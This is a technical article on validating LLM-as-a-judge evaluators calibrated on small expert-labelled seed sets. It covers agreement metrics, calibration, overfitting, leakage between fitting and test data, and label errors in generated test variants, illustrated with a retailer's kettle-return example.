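# Validating LLM judges calibrated on a small expert seed, and the risk of circular evaluation

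## From a few expert cases to a large test set: the pipeline and its terms

To evaluate a large language model (LLM), evaluators give it questions or tasks and grade its answers. A program can grade arithmetic or code. Open-ended answers, such as legal advice or a reply to an angry customer, need judgment, and in specialised subjects that judgment must come from experts. Experts are few, slow and expensive, so evaluation teams often start with a few dozen cases that experts have written and labelled, then have one language model write many similar cases and another grade the answers.

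The starting sets are small. Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls 20 to 50 simple tasks "a great start" and describes human graders as the gold standard for quality, but expensive and slow. Models can end up grading far more cases than people do. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of the risks of AI agents at work, 45 workers rated ten scenarios for each of ten job roles, while a Gemini model rated all 8,356 scenarios. The average originality rating was 2.96 out of 5 from the workers and 1.80 from the model. These averages cover different sets of scenarios, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the model's error, but it gives some reason to ask how far a model's ratings can be trusted.

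The practice got its name from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that when GPT-4 picked the better of two chatbot answers, it agreed with human raters (mostly graduate students) in 85% of non-tied votes, while humans agreed with each other in 81%. LLM judges are now routine. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey in which 92% of teams ran them in their software deployment pipelines. But Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that many studies relying on model-made labels never explicitly measure how well the model agrees with people.

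### The five steps, and who decides the label at each

Suppose a retailer wants to test a customer-service model. Its experts write 100 cases, each with a question, an answer and a pass/fail label. In one, a customer asks to return an opened kettle after 40 days, and the answer agrees to the return. The shop's policy allows only 30 days, so the expert labels it a fail. Fifty of the cases go into the pipeline. The other 50, the held-out cases, are not used until the judge is finished.

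The pipeline begins with the seed set, the small set of expert cases that the later steps build on. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide from hamel.dev, recommends one principal domain expert who starts with about 30 examples, marks each as pass or fail, and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to follow. *Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends 30 to 50 samples and preferably three experts, whose majority vote settles the label. To save time, the Chrome guide also allows a model to propose labels and reasons, which the experts then audit and fix. Any mistake they overlook enters the seed set as an expert label.

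An error in one seed can spread to many generated scenarios, so each seed in *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that serve several users at once, went through roughly four to nine rounds of revision.

The next step is to fit the judge, the model that scores answers in place of a human rater. It is usually a general-purpose model with a carefully written prompt containing the experts' criteria and a few of their labelled cases. Developers run it on the fitting set (here the same 50 seed cases), look at the cases where its verdict differs from the expert's, revise the prompt and try again. When the two differ, they usually treat the expert's label as correct. At Honeycomb, a software company, three rounds brought judge and expert to more than 90% agreement, according to hamel.dev. Agreement on cases that guided the revisions overstates how well the judge matches the expert, so Chrome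 for Developers recommends a final test on 15 to 20 new expert-labelled samples.

In the third step, a model called the generator writes variants, which are new test cases based on the seeds. With 20 variants for each of 50 seeds, the retailer gets 1,000 variants in 50 seed families, each made up of a seed and its 20 variants. It is less clear who labels the variants. If a variant is only a new question, it has no pass/fail label until a model answers the question and a grader reads the answer. If it also includes an answer, its label is either copied from the seed or assigned by the generator. Copying is safe when the generator changes the kettle to a toaster, but when it changes 40 days to 20, the same answer becomes correct and the copied "fail" is wrong.

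In the fourth step, bulk acceptance, people return to the pipeline to approve generated cases in batches, reviewing each case lightly or checking only a sample. They can overrule a label, and they decide the labels of the variants they read closely. The other variants keep the label that the generator or the seed gave them, and the reviewers' approval adds little judgment.

The last step is scoring. The target model, the one the retailer wants to evaluate, answers the questions in the 1,000 variants, and the judge passes or fails each answer. The headline score is the share that pass. No expert has seen these answers, so their labels come only from the judge.

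*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is a real example of this kind of pipeline. It expanded 112 expert-written scenarios, seven for each of 16 kinds of risk, into a test set of 1,072, with human checks on a sample. The same model, GPT-5.4, wrote the new scenarios and served as the main judge.

### Measuring the judge on one table

To find out how far the judge can replace the experts, the retailer freezes the judge's prompt and runs it on the 50 held-out cases. The experts labelled 25 of these answers good and 25 bad. The judge passes 23 of the good ones and fails 18 of the bad ones.

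| | Experts: good | Experts: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Judge: fail | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

All the usual measures come from these four inner cells.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 23 / 25 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 18 / 25 | 0.72 |
| Youden's J | 0.92 + 0.72 − 1 | 0.64 |
| Raw agreement | (23 + 18) / 50 | 82% |
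| Chance agreement | (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5) | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) | 0.64 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. This judge is lenient, failing two of the 25 good answers but passing seven of the 25 bad ones. With only 25 answers of each kind, changing one verdict moves the corresponding figure by four percentage points.

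Some guides reverse the labels. Chrome for Developers treats a fail as the "positive" result because its judge is meant to catch bad outputs. This swaps sensitivity and specificity but does not change J.

Youden's J combines the two rates into one number. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, such as one that flips a coin or passes everything. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why J matters when the aim is to compare target models. The pass rate a judge reports is made up of good answers it passes and bad answers it passes by mistake:

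reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate rises, the reported rate rises by J times as much. For two target models with true pass rates of 50% and 60%, the retailer's judge would report 60% and 66.4%. Both scores are too high, and the difference between them has shrunk from ten points to 6.4.

Raw agreement is the easiest measure to explain, but it is easy to misread because two raters who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. In the example, the judge passes 60% of the answers and the experts pass 50%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say pass in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and both would say fail in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible. The judge and the experts agree on 82% of the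 answers, which is 32 points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.64.

Kappa and J are equal here only because the experts' labels split evenly. Suppose 45 of the 50 held-out answers were good and 5 bad, and the judge had the same error rates on good and bad answers as before. Expected raw agreement would rise to 90%, kappa would fall to about 0.54, and J would stay at 0.64. A judge that passed every answer would also reach 90% agreement on that set, but its kappa and J would both be zero.

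The choice of metric can change which judge a team picks. Collot and colleagues describe two candidates tested on 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless answers, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 versus 0.85) because most of the answers are harmless, but the first has a higher Youden's J (0.61 versus 0.49).

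They also object to using kappa to choose a judge, because it measures consistency between two raters when the task is to measure accuracy against a known truth. Chrome for Developers uses it anyway, and asks for at least 0.61 between experts before any judge is built. The disagreement is partly about whether expert labels count as the truth. Kappa is a sensible way to compare two experts when neither is assumed to be right. Once a team has decided to treat the experts' labels as the truth, sensitivity and specificity are more informative because they show which way the judge errs. The retailer's judge would meet the 0.61 threshold even though it passes 28% of bad answers.

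### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Developers who call a judge calibrated may mean that they have adjusted it until its verdicts match experts'. Anthropic uses the word this way when it advises that LLM judges be "closely calibrated with human experts". The retailer's judge is calibrated in this sense, to the extent the table above shows.

In statistics, calibration has a different meaning. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the standard definition: of the answers to which a judge assigns a 0.8 probability of being correct, about 80% should be correct. This definition doesn't apply to a judge like the retailer's, which outputs only "pass" or "fail" and no probabilities.

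A judge's estimated probabilities can differ widely from observed frequencies. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test on 490 pairs of answers in which a judge estimated the probability that answer A was better than answer B. Where its estimates averaged 0.88, A won 76% of the time. Where they averaged 0.69, A won only 46% of the time, so favouring A was slightly less accurate than choosing at random.

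Newer models still have this problem. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra in August 2026 to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, but its prediction error was three times what the sampling of annotators alone would produce, and its confidence did not predict its error. A second experiment asked the same model to predict the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence was about 91 when it had no information about the weighting, but fell to about 15 when the descriptions were strong and its predictions nearly perfect.

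Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. A judge that assigned a probability of 0.5 to every held-out case would be perfectly calibrated in the statistical sense, since half the answers are good, but it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. A judge can also rank answers perfectly from best to worst but assign them badly wrong probabilities. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, found that fine-tuned and merely prompted versions of the same judges had similar statistical calibration despite different accuracy. Afrin and Shihab stress that statistical calibration is specific to a particular distribution of cases, so a judge whose probabilities are sound on one task may be poorly calibrated on another.

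*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "calibration dataset" in a different sense, which causes some confusion. There it means a set of human-labelled cases for estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity, so that evaluators can correct the judge's scores without adjusting the judge itself. The judge has to be frozen before this set is used, and the retailer's 50 held-out cases can serve the purpose.

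### Whose judgment a number rests on

The retailer has several figures that look similar but are based on different evidence. The sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.72 come from the 50 answers, which experts labelled without the judge's help. The target model's pass rate on the 1,000 variants depends on the judge's verdicts. Any labels attached to the variants come from the generator or from seed labels that may no longer fit, and a reviewer approved the batch.

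Suppose the retailer then tests the judge against those 1,000 variant labels, because 1,000 looks more impressive than 50, and finds 95% agreement. The judge may be excellent, or it may share a mistake with the model that produced the labels. This is the risk of circular evaluation, where the evidence depends on the thing it is meant to test. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) raises this objection to an existing benchmark for judges, most of whose reference labels came from an LLM judge. Every number from such a pipeline therefore needs a check on whether it still rests on an expert's judgment or only on a model's.

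## Fitting a judge to the expert cases

The retailer has 50 expert cases for fitting its judge, each with the expert's reason for the pass or fail. It can use them to revise the judge's prompt by hand, to search for a better prompt automatically, to retrain the model, or to adjust the judge's scores afterwards.

### The loop, step by step

The developer starts by turning the experts' reasons into a rubric, a written set of grading rules. If an expert failed the kettle answer for accepting a return after 40 days, the developer adds a rule about the 30-day limit. The examples in the judge's prompt also include the experts' reasons. The developer then runs the judge on the fitting set and reads every case where it disagrees with the expert to find the cause, which is the slow part. The rubric may lack a rule, the judge may lack a fact that the expert knew, or the expert's label may be wrong.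 The developer fixes the cause and runs the judge again.

At Honeycomb, the developer sent the expert a spreadsheet of the judge's verdicts and critiques, and the expert filled in a second version. The differences guided the next prompt. According to the hamel.dev guide, most faulty judge prompts have poor examples, with terse critiques, too little variety, or missing background information. After two rounds of review, its author mainly looks for cases that resemble known errors, but always adds some random ones. Cases chosen because they look difficult help find faults but give a poor estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

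The balance of passes and fails among the examples also matters. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the mix of "yes" and "no" labels in the judge's examples. Examples skewed towards "yes" raised the model's measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one video question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, without bringing the judge closer to human raters. An equal skew towards "no" did little harm. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, since the experiment used only one generator and one judge, but balancing the examples takes little effort.

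### Four ways to fit a judge, and the labels each needs

Revising the prompt by hand needs the fewest labels. A few dozen are enough to start, because a person reads each mismatch and can tell a real pattern from an odd case.

Automatic prompt search replaces that person with a program that proposes prompts, scores them on labelled cases and keeps the best. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods. In Rubric Synthesis, a strong model writes 12 new rubrics, and the program keeps the best one from among these and the current rubric. In GEPA, a model studies the judge's mistakes and proposes revisions, and the program keeps prompts that do well on different subsets of the cases. Two other methods leave the instructions unchanged and only choose which examples to show the judge.

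Kleinkop and colleagues tested the methods on streams of 500 turns from online-shop conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. The first search ran after 20 labelled turns and the last after 417. No method was best for both of the judge models they tried, and the gains did not always last. In one set of runs, a version of Rubric Synthesis cut the judge's error by 58% compared with the original prompt. When they changed the mix of high and low ratings in the stream, the error became 12% larger than the original prompt's. After further searches, it was 25% smaller than the original prompt's. They think the rubric had become specialised to the earlier cases, though they don't claim to have proved it. Their setup also supplied a correct label for every case immediately, which a deployed system rarely has.

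With fewer labels, it is hard to tell whether a search has worked. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 labelled samples to choose a judge's examples and ten to test the result. The judge's alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but ten samples are too few to rule out luck. According to the hamel.dev guide, its author has had little success with prompt optimisers and usually edits by hand.

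A search program can also select a prompt for the wrong reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search that replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. Since the human scores were mostly near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search picked the placeholder, a mistake that only a human audit caught.

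Some teams try to avoid expert labels altogether. *AutoRefine* (2026) fits judges of computer code to later outcomes in the workflow, which serve as labels, and uses a "teacher" to explain or withhold each one. Such outcomes are plentiful but noisy, because reviewers accept or reject a code change for many reasons besides its quality. The retailer would have the same problem if it counted every answer that drew no complaint as a pass, since customers rarely complain when a shop wrongly accepts a return.

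Fine-tuning changes the judge model's weights instead of its prompt. It usually takes hundreds or thousands of labelled cases, so 50 are rarely enough. A team could have another model label more cases, but the judge would learn to reproduce that model's judgments as well as the experts'.

The fourth method leaves the judge as it is and fits a statistical map from its scores to human ones. The simplest map is temperature scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. It divides the judge's raw score by a number T, chosen on labelled cases, before converting the result to a probability. Because T is the only number to estimate, the method needs few labels. A T above 1 pulls overconfident probabilities towards 0.5, but it never changes which of two answers scores higher.

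Quantile matching is more flexible. If 70% of answers fall below a certain judge score, it converts that score into the human score that 70% of answers fall below. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) fits a separate map for each task, so every new task needs its own labels. Either kind of map can help with a judge that is consistently too generous, but not with one that ranks bad answers above good ones. Neither is much use to the retailer, whose judge outputs only "pass" or "fail".

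### Six rounds of revision

Wahi also gives an unusually complete record of a fitting loop. The judge rated the quality of 54 software directories from 1 to 5. After each change to the judge's prompt, Wahi measured how often its ratings matched the reference labels exactly and how far they were from the labels on average.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
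| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in frontend code | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, not after | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of sensible edits produced no clear improvement. The only gain came from making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged. Wahi's explanation is that a model that gives the score first then produces reasons to justify it. Honeycomb's prompt already asked for the critique first.

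Round 6 beat the original rubric by only three directories, so its lead of more than nine percentage points over round 5 overstates the gain. Wahi ran each round once. Rerunning an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case, so the gain may well be real, but it needs to be replicated with other models.

Senior engineers provided the reference labels for only 15 of the 54 directories. A model that Wahi had tuned to match those engineers labelled the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between two models. Wahi admits this and says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

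### When the experts change their standard

The loop assumes that the expert labels stay correct while the judge is adjusted to match them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that the labels often don't. Nine practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets, and used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks from their grades. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they revised those criteria as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift.

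Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

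More practice may not fix this. Shankar and colleagues argue that people adapt their criteria to the answers they see, so a new target model with new kinds of mistakes could start the process again. The study was small, with sessions of about an hour, but the Honeycomb expert had a similar experience. Reading the judge's critiques made him realise that he had been inconsistent on edge cases. Some of the rise in agreement at Honeycomb may therefore have come from the expert's grades shifting towards the judge's.

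Suppose the retailer's expert passes case 5, in which the answer correctly refuses a late return. By case 40, the expert has seen answers that refuse politely and suggest a repair service, and now thinks a bare refusal should fail. If the developer still treats the label on case 5 as correct, the judge will learn a standard that the expert has dropped, and any variants that copy the label will repeat the mistake. Once the rubric has settled, the retailer should have its experts review all 50 fitting labels. They should then check the held-out labels against the same rubric, before they see any of the judge's verdicts on those cases.

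Experts can also find the limits of a rule sooner by labelling several similar cases together. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Model Co-Evolution*, built a tool for this and tested it with 12 people who were writing moderation rules for a student forum and for restaurant reviews. When the model misjudged a post, the participant explained why. The tool then generated three similar posts for the participant to label, and suggested a new rule based on the results. For the kettle, the similar cases might be a return after 29 days, a return after 31 days, or a return in an unopened box.

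Participants later labelled 20 real posts that they had not used for writing the rules. The researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. It averaged 0.68 with the tool and 0.58 with a simpler version, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.088). A later version of the study, with 16 participants, also found closer agreement when people used the tool. The participants were instructing a moderation model, but its task of sorting posts into acceptable and unacceptable is much the same as a judge's. It isn't clear how much the neighbourhoods themselves helped, because people using the full tool in the first study also built larger test sets, with about 13 cases instead of seven.

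Generated cases can be good enough for refining a judge's criteria. In *Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab et al., 2025), 24 practitioners refined a judge's criteria, once with model-written cases and once with cases they wrote or chose themselves. The resulting criteria matched the participants' own judgments about equally well, and 83% of participants preferred the generated cases. However, the same model wrote and judged the cases, so there may have been mistakes that neither step could reveal.

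### Why the score on the fitting set is too high

Trying many prompts inflates the best score even when no prompt is better than the others. Suppose the retailer tries 20 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 0.80. On 50 cases, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) ≈ 0.057

so most of the prompts will score between about 0.74 and 0.86. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore appear to score about

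0.80 + 1.87 × 0.057 ≈ 0.91

An exact calculation with whole cases gives 0.90. The retailer would see an improvement of about ten points that doesn't exist. In practice the prompts' errors are not independent, because the prompts tend to fail on the same difficult cases. If the correlation between the prompts' scores is 0.5, the expected best score falls to about 0.87. On new cases, the winning prompt should fall back to about 0.80.

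More labels reduce this effect but don't remove every kind of overfitting. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tuned a judge prompt on 540 human-labelled texts, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.555 on the tuning cases and 0.350 on 108 held-out cases. The drop was probably not just due to harder cases, because three other models (one of them at two settings) showed no such drop with the same prompt. Kimi K3's kappa, for example, went from 0.712 to 0.711.

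This affected the study's main result. The researchers tested whether models describe false statements less faithfully than true ones. The difference was 0.177 points on a five-point scale in DeepSeek's ratings and 0.049 in Kimi's. Without the held-out labels and the other judges, the researchers might have reported a much larger effect.

Wahi reports an even larger gap. A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories matched 80% of their labels but only 51.9% across all 54. Engineers labelled the 15 tuning directories and a model labelled the other 39, so some of the gap may reflect the change of labeller rather than overfitting, the more obvious explanation.

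### Leaks between fitting and testing

A test case leaks when information about it reaches the judge before the test. The most obvious leak is scoring the judge on a case that also appears in its prompt. Suppose ten of the retailer's 50 fitting cases are prompt examples. If the judge copies those ten answers and gets 80% of the other 40 right, it will score 42 out of 50, or 84%.

Leakage through variants is harder to see. If the retailer randomly set aside 200 of its 1,000 variants as a test set, the fitting material would still contain each one's seed and, on average, about 15 other variants from the same seed family. A judge fitted on the kettle case could then be tested on the same case with a toaster in place of the kettle. Any split therefore has to keep whole seed families together. Even that isn't enough in the retailer's pipeline, because all 1,000 variants come from the 50 fitting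 cases, so only the held-out cases can test the judge on something new.

Information can also leak through the rubric. Wahi rejects prompt edits that copy a run of about ten words from a training case, and checks whether each new rule would still be correct if someone replaced all the test cases. The 30-day limit passes this check because it comes from the shop's policy, but a rule to be strict about kettles fails if it was added because two kettle cases went wrong.

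People also cause leaks when they look at test results and then change the prompt. Wahi's system keeps the held-out cases away from the models that revise the prompt and records only an overall pass rate. Even that rate leaks information about the held-out cases if a developer uses it to choose between prompts. After 20 such comparisons, the held-out score is biased upward, just as the fitting score is.

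### What to freeze before validation

Before opening the held-out set, the retailer should therefore freeze everything that can change a verdict. This includes the exact model version, the whole prompt with its examples in order, and settings such as randomness and reasoning effort. If the judge gives numerical scores, the retailer should also freeze the statistical map and the passing score. The program that reads the judge's output should be frozen too, along with a rule for unreadable replies, because a silent default of 3 was enough to make Wahi's empty rubric win.

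The retailer should also freeze the rubric, the held-out labels, the measure of agreement and the lowest acceptable result in advance. If it changes the judge after seeing the held-out results, those 50 cases become part of the fitting set, and the retailer needs new held-out cases. It also needs new labels if customers' questions change, even if the judge stays the same, as the fragile gains in *PromptOps* suggest.

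### Validating with 25 labels per model

Many teams can't collect a large held-out set. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, faced this problem at IBM, where few experts know the old programming language COBOL. Six models each explained the same 25 pieces of COBOL code. Seven experts rated the explanations from 1 to 7, with only one expert assigned to each piece of code. The researchers wanted to know which of two candidate judges agreed more closely with the experts.

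Their method, SparseAlign, first ranks the six models by their average human score. It treats models as tied if their averages are close (within 0.23 points here), then tries to break each tie by a vote among the experts, weighted by how many explanations each expert rated. It then ranks the models by the judge's scores. The alignment score starts at 1 and loses points for pairs of models that the judge orders differently from the experts, and for differences between the judge's average scores and the experts' averages.

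The two real judges had alignment scores of 0.76 and 0.74. For comparison, the researchers made up two other judges. One gave random ratings and scored 0.589, and the other copied the experts with a few small changes and scored 0.866. The 0.02 gap between the real judges means little, because six models make only 15 pairs, and reversing a single pair that the method treats as certain changes the score by about 0.03.

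The human ranking is itself uncertain, as the individual ratings printed in the paper show. The models with the highest and lowest averages differ by 0.88 points, with a standard error of about 0.29, so the experts' preference there is fairly clear. Two models in the middle averaged 4.80 and 4.52, a difference of 0.28 with a standard error of about 0.31, yet SparseAlign treats their order as certain. The experts preferred the first model on ten pieces of code and the second on five, and rated them equally on the other ten. A judge that reversed these two models would lose points for contradicting a preference that the experts may not have.

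SparseAlign also compares only averages and rankings, so a judge could do well on it and still often be wrong about individual answers. The retailer needs individual verdicts, and 25 labels give limited information about those too. They can be used to rule out a judge that guesses at random, since it would get 20 or more of 25 right only about once in 500 tries. They are much less useful for choosing between two decent judges. If one has a true accuracy of 0.90 and the other 0.80, and their errors are independent, the better judge will tie or lose on 25 cases about one time in five.

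## Generating variants and deciding what label they carry

The retailer now uses its 50 fitting cases as seeds, and the generator writes 20 variants of each. It can reword a case, change a detail or write something almost new. The further a variant moves from its seed, the less we can rely on the expert's label. The table lists the kinds of variant roughly from safest to riskiest.

| Kind of variant | Example from the kettle case | Does the seed's "fail" carry over? |
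|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same request in other words | Usually |
| Changed surface detail | A toaster instead of a kettle | Yes, if the policy treats both alike |
| Changed decisive fact | 20 days instead of 40 | No, the label should flip |
| Harder version | The same request inside a long complaint with several dates | Only if the additions don't affect the answer |
| New scenario on the same theme | A refund for a late delivery | No, it needs a new label |

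If a variant is only a question, its expected answer can go wrong in the same way. For example, an expert's note that the shop should refuse the return becomes wrong when the variant puts the customer within the 30 days.

### Rewording that changes the answer

Suppose the shop also takes back faulty goods for a year. In the seed case, the customer has had the kettle for 40 days and wants to return it because "it doesn't suit my kitchen". The answer agrees to the return, so the expert fails it. The generator rewords the reason as "it doesn't work in my kitchen". That is a fair paraphrase, but most shop staff would read it as a report of a fault. Agreeing to the return is now correct, so the copied "fail" label is wrong. If the retailer tested its judge on this variant, the judge would lose a point for correctly passing the answer and gain one for failing it.

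How often rewording changes a question's meaning depends on the method of rewording and on who checks the result. For *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive models are to the wording of a question, a model compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals and found five whose meaning had changed. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 94% of the time, so the true number could be well above five.

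In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used human checkers and found far more damage. They rewrote test questions to imitate English as a second language, or added typing errors, and kept the original answers. Members of the team then judged whether each question kept its meaning and the information needed to answer it. Between 60% and 73% of the second-language rewrites kept both, depending on the style. With typing errors, the figure fell from 88% at the lightest setting to 63% at the heaviest.

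The same rewrites cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 96.8% to between 71.7% and 87.4%. Some of that drop is probably due to rewrites that made questions unanswerable rather than to a weakness in the model, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The retailer would have the same problem if a rewrite in broken English dropped the words "40 days".

### Surface details and decisive facts

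A careful edit to a single detail can be safer than a careless paraphrase. *UNMASK* (2026) removed features that a text classifier might wrongly rely on, aiming to keep each text's label. A reviewer checked 100 edits that a model had already accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label. Most of the errors were subtle. For example, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, an edit could change the answer from a clear "yes" to "can't tell".

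Whether a detail matters depends on the case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models answering medical questions, includes a patient who needs a first dose of heparin, a blood thinner. Changing the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg changed the model's answer, as it should, because the dose depends on weight. In another case, changing a man to a woman didn't change the answer. But many medical questions don't depend on weight, and some do depend on sex. A generator told to "change only irrelevant details" therefore has to know the subject well enough to tell which those are.

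Deliberately changing a decisive fact tests whether the judge applies the rule or only recognises the topic. The retailer should expect the label to flip, but it can't assume that every such edit will flip it. At 20 days, agreeing to the return is correct only if no other rule forbids it, such as a ban on returning opened goods.

If a rule is precise enough, a program can compute the new label. *A2RBench* (2026) does this for abstract puzzles. Each seed has a rule written as code, a model writes up to nine new sets of inputs, and the code computes the answers. Each new puzzle costs half a cent, compared with 19 cents for a seed. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for questions about data such as heart recordings and share prices. A model writes each question template as a small program that selects the data and calculates the answer.

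The retailer could write a program that calculates whether the shop should accept a return from the number of days and the condition of the goods. The program couldn't assess whether a refusal was polite, so an expert would still have to label that. If the program's author forgot the rule on faulty goods, the program would mislabel every variant that depended on that rule.

### Harder versions

Evaluators often want harder variants because the target model already passes most of the seeds. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) searches for them automatically while keeping the expected answer fixed. In each of four rounds, a model writes 11 variants of a case. Other model calls check that each variant is realistic and still contains the evidence for the expected answer. Of the variants that pass these checks, the program keeps those on which the target model does worst. On financial,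 medical and legal questions, the search found harder versions of 52% of cases, compared with about 13% for a single attempt.

If changing a question also changes its correct answer, the new question can look harder than it is, because the target model may answer it correctly and still be marked wrong against the old answer. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of changing the fiscal period in a question about a company's accounts.

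Selecting for difficulty concentrates such errors. Suppose the correct answer has changed unnoticed in 100 of 1,000 harder variants, and a check removes 80 of those without rejecting any good ones. Only 20 of the remaining 920 are wrong, or 2.2%. If the target model fails 20% of the good variants and 95% of the wrong ones, then keeping only its failures leaves 180 good variants and 19 wrong ones, which raises the error rate to 9.5%.

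It isn't clear how well HARDEN's check works. People who reviewed 40 variants accepted 39, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected. Either the check discards many good variants or the reviewers missed real errors. In a second test, on 21 pairs of financial questions that the researchers had labelled themselves, the check was right 86% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues call this evidence mixed, and 21 pairs are too few to show how reliable the check is.

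### New scenarios, and answers written to fit a label

A new scenario shares only its theme with the seed, and even the theme can be wrong. Two people reviewed 160 of the scenarios a model wrote for Jia and colleagues and recorded problems in only 13. Mismatches between a scenario and its assigned risk category were among the most common problems.

The surest remedy is to have people label every new case, but this is expensive. For *UReason* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, a model wrote ten candidates for each of 500 seeds. Three experts judged each of the 5,000 candidates, and people set all the final labels. They kept three of the ten candidates per seed.

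It takes less work to choose the label first and ask the generator for an answer that fits it. In EvalAssist, IBM's tool for refining a judge's criteria, the user requests a number of answers in each category, such as toxic and non-toxic, and can also request borderline cases. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of the results. In one, DeepSeek V3 was asked for a toxic reply to a customer who wanted to update billing details. It wrote that the system might be "a little finicky" and that the customer would need some patience. Few people would call that reply toxic, although that was the label requested.

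Their example of a counterfactual edit fails in a similar way. The model replaced an insult at the start of a reply with a friendly offer of help. The rest of the reply, which the model had not been asked to change, still suggested that the customer shouldn't be using the internet, so it would be wrong to change the label from "toxic" to "non-toxic" just because the insult was gone.

Before building the tool, the researchers interviewed five practitioners at IBM about generated test data. Only one, an AI engineer, regularly used such data to expand small sets of client examples, for instance from 10 question-and-answer pairs to 30. Two avoided it for final evaluation, one used it for training but not for evaluation, and one regarded it as a last resort, calling it a "copy of a copy" in which each step can amplify bias or add mistakes. Others worried that models would in effect be tested on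 their own output, and many doubted that a model could write the ambiguous cases a good test needs.

They were still open to generated cases, but wanted to review them in batches of three to five before generating more, and to see the reasons for each label. In a pilot study, also with five people, participants who had to write their own test cases struggled, and those who tried the generator found it quicker. Both views are reasonable. A generated case can help a developer notice a gap in the criteria even if its label is wrong, because the developer reads it. In a test set of 1,000 cases, nobody may read it, so a wrong label could go unnoticed.

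### Bloom: a test set grown from a description

Models have written evaluations for several years. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used models to produce more than 100 sets of questions that test for behaviours such as repeating a user's political views back to them. Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, automates the whole process, from writing the scenarios to scoring the results.

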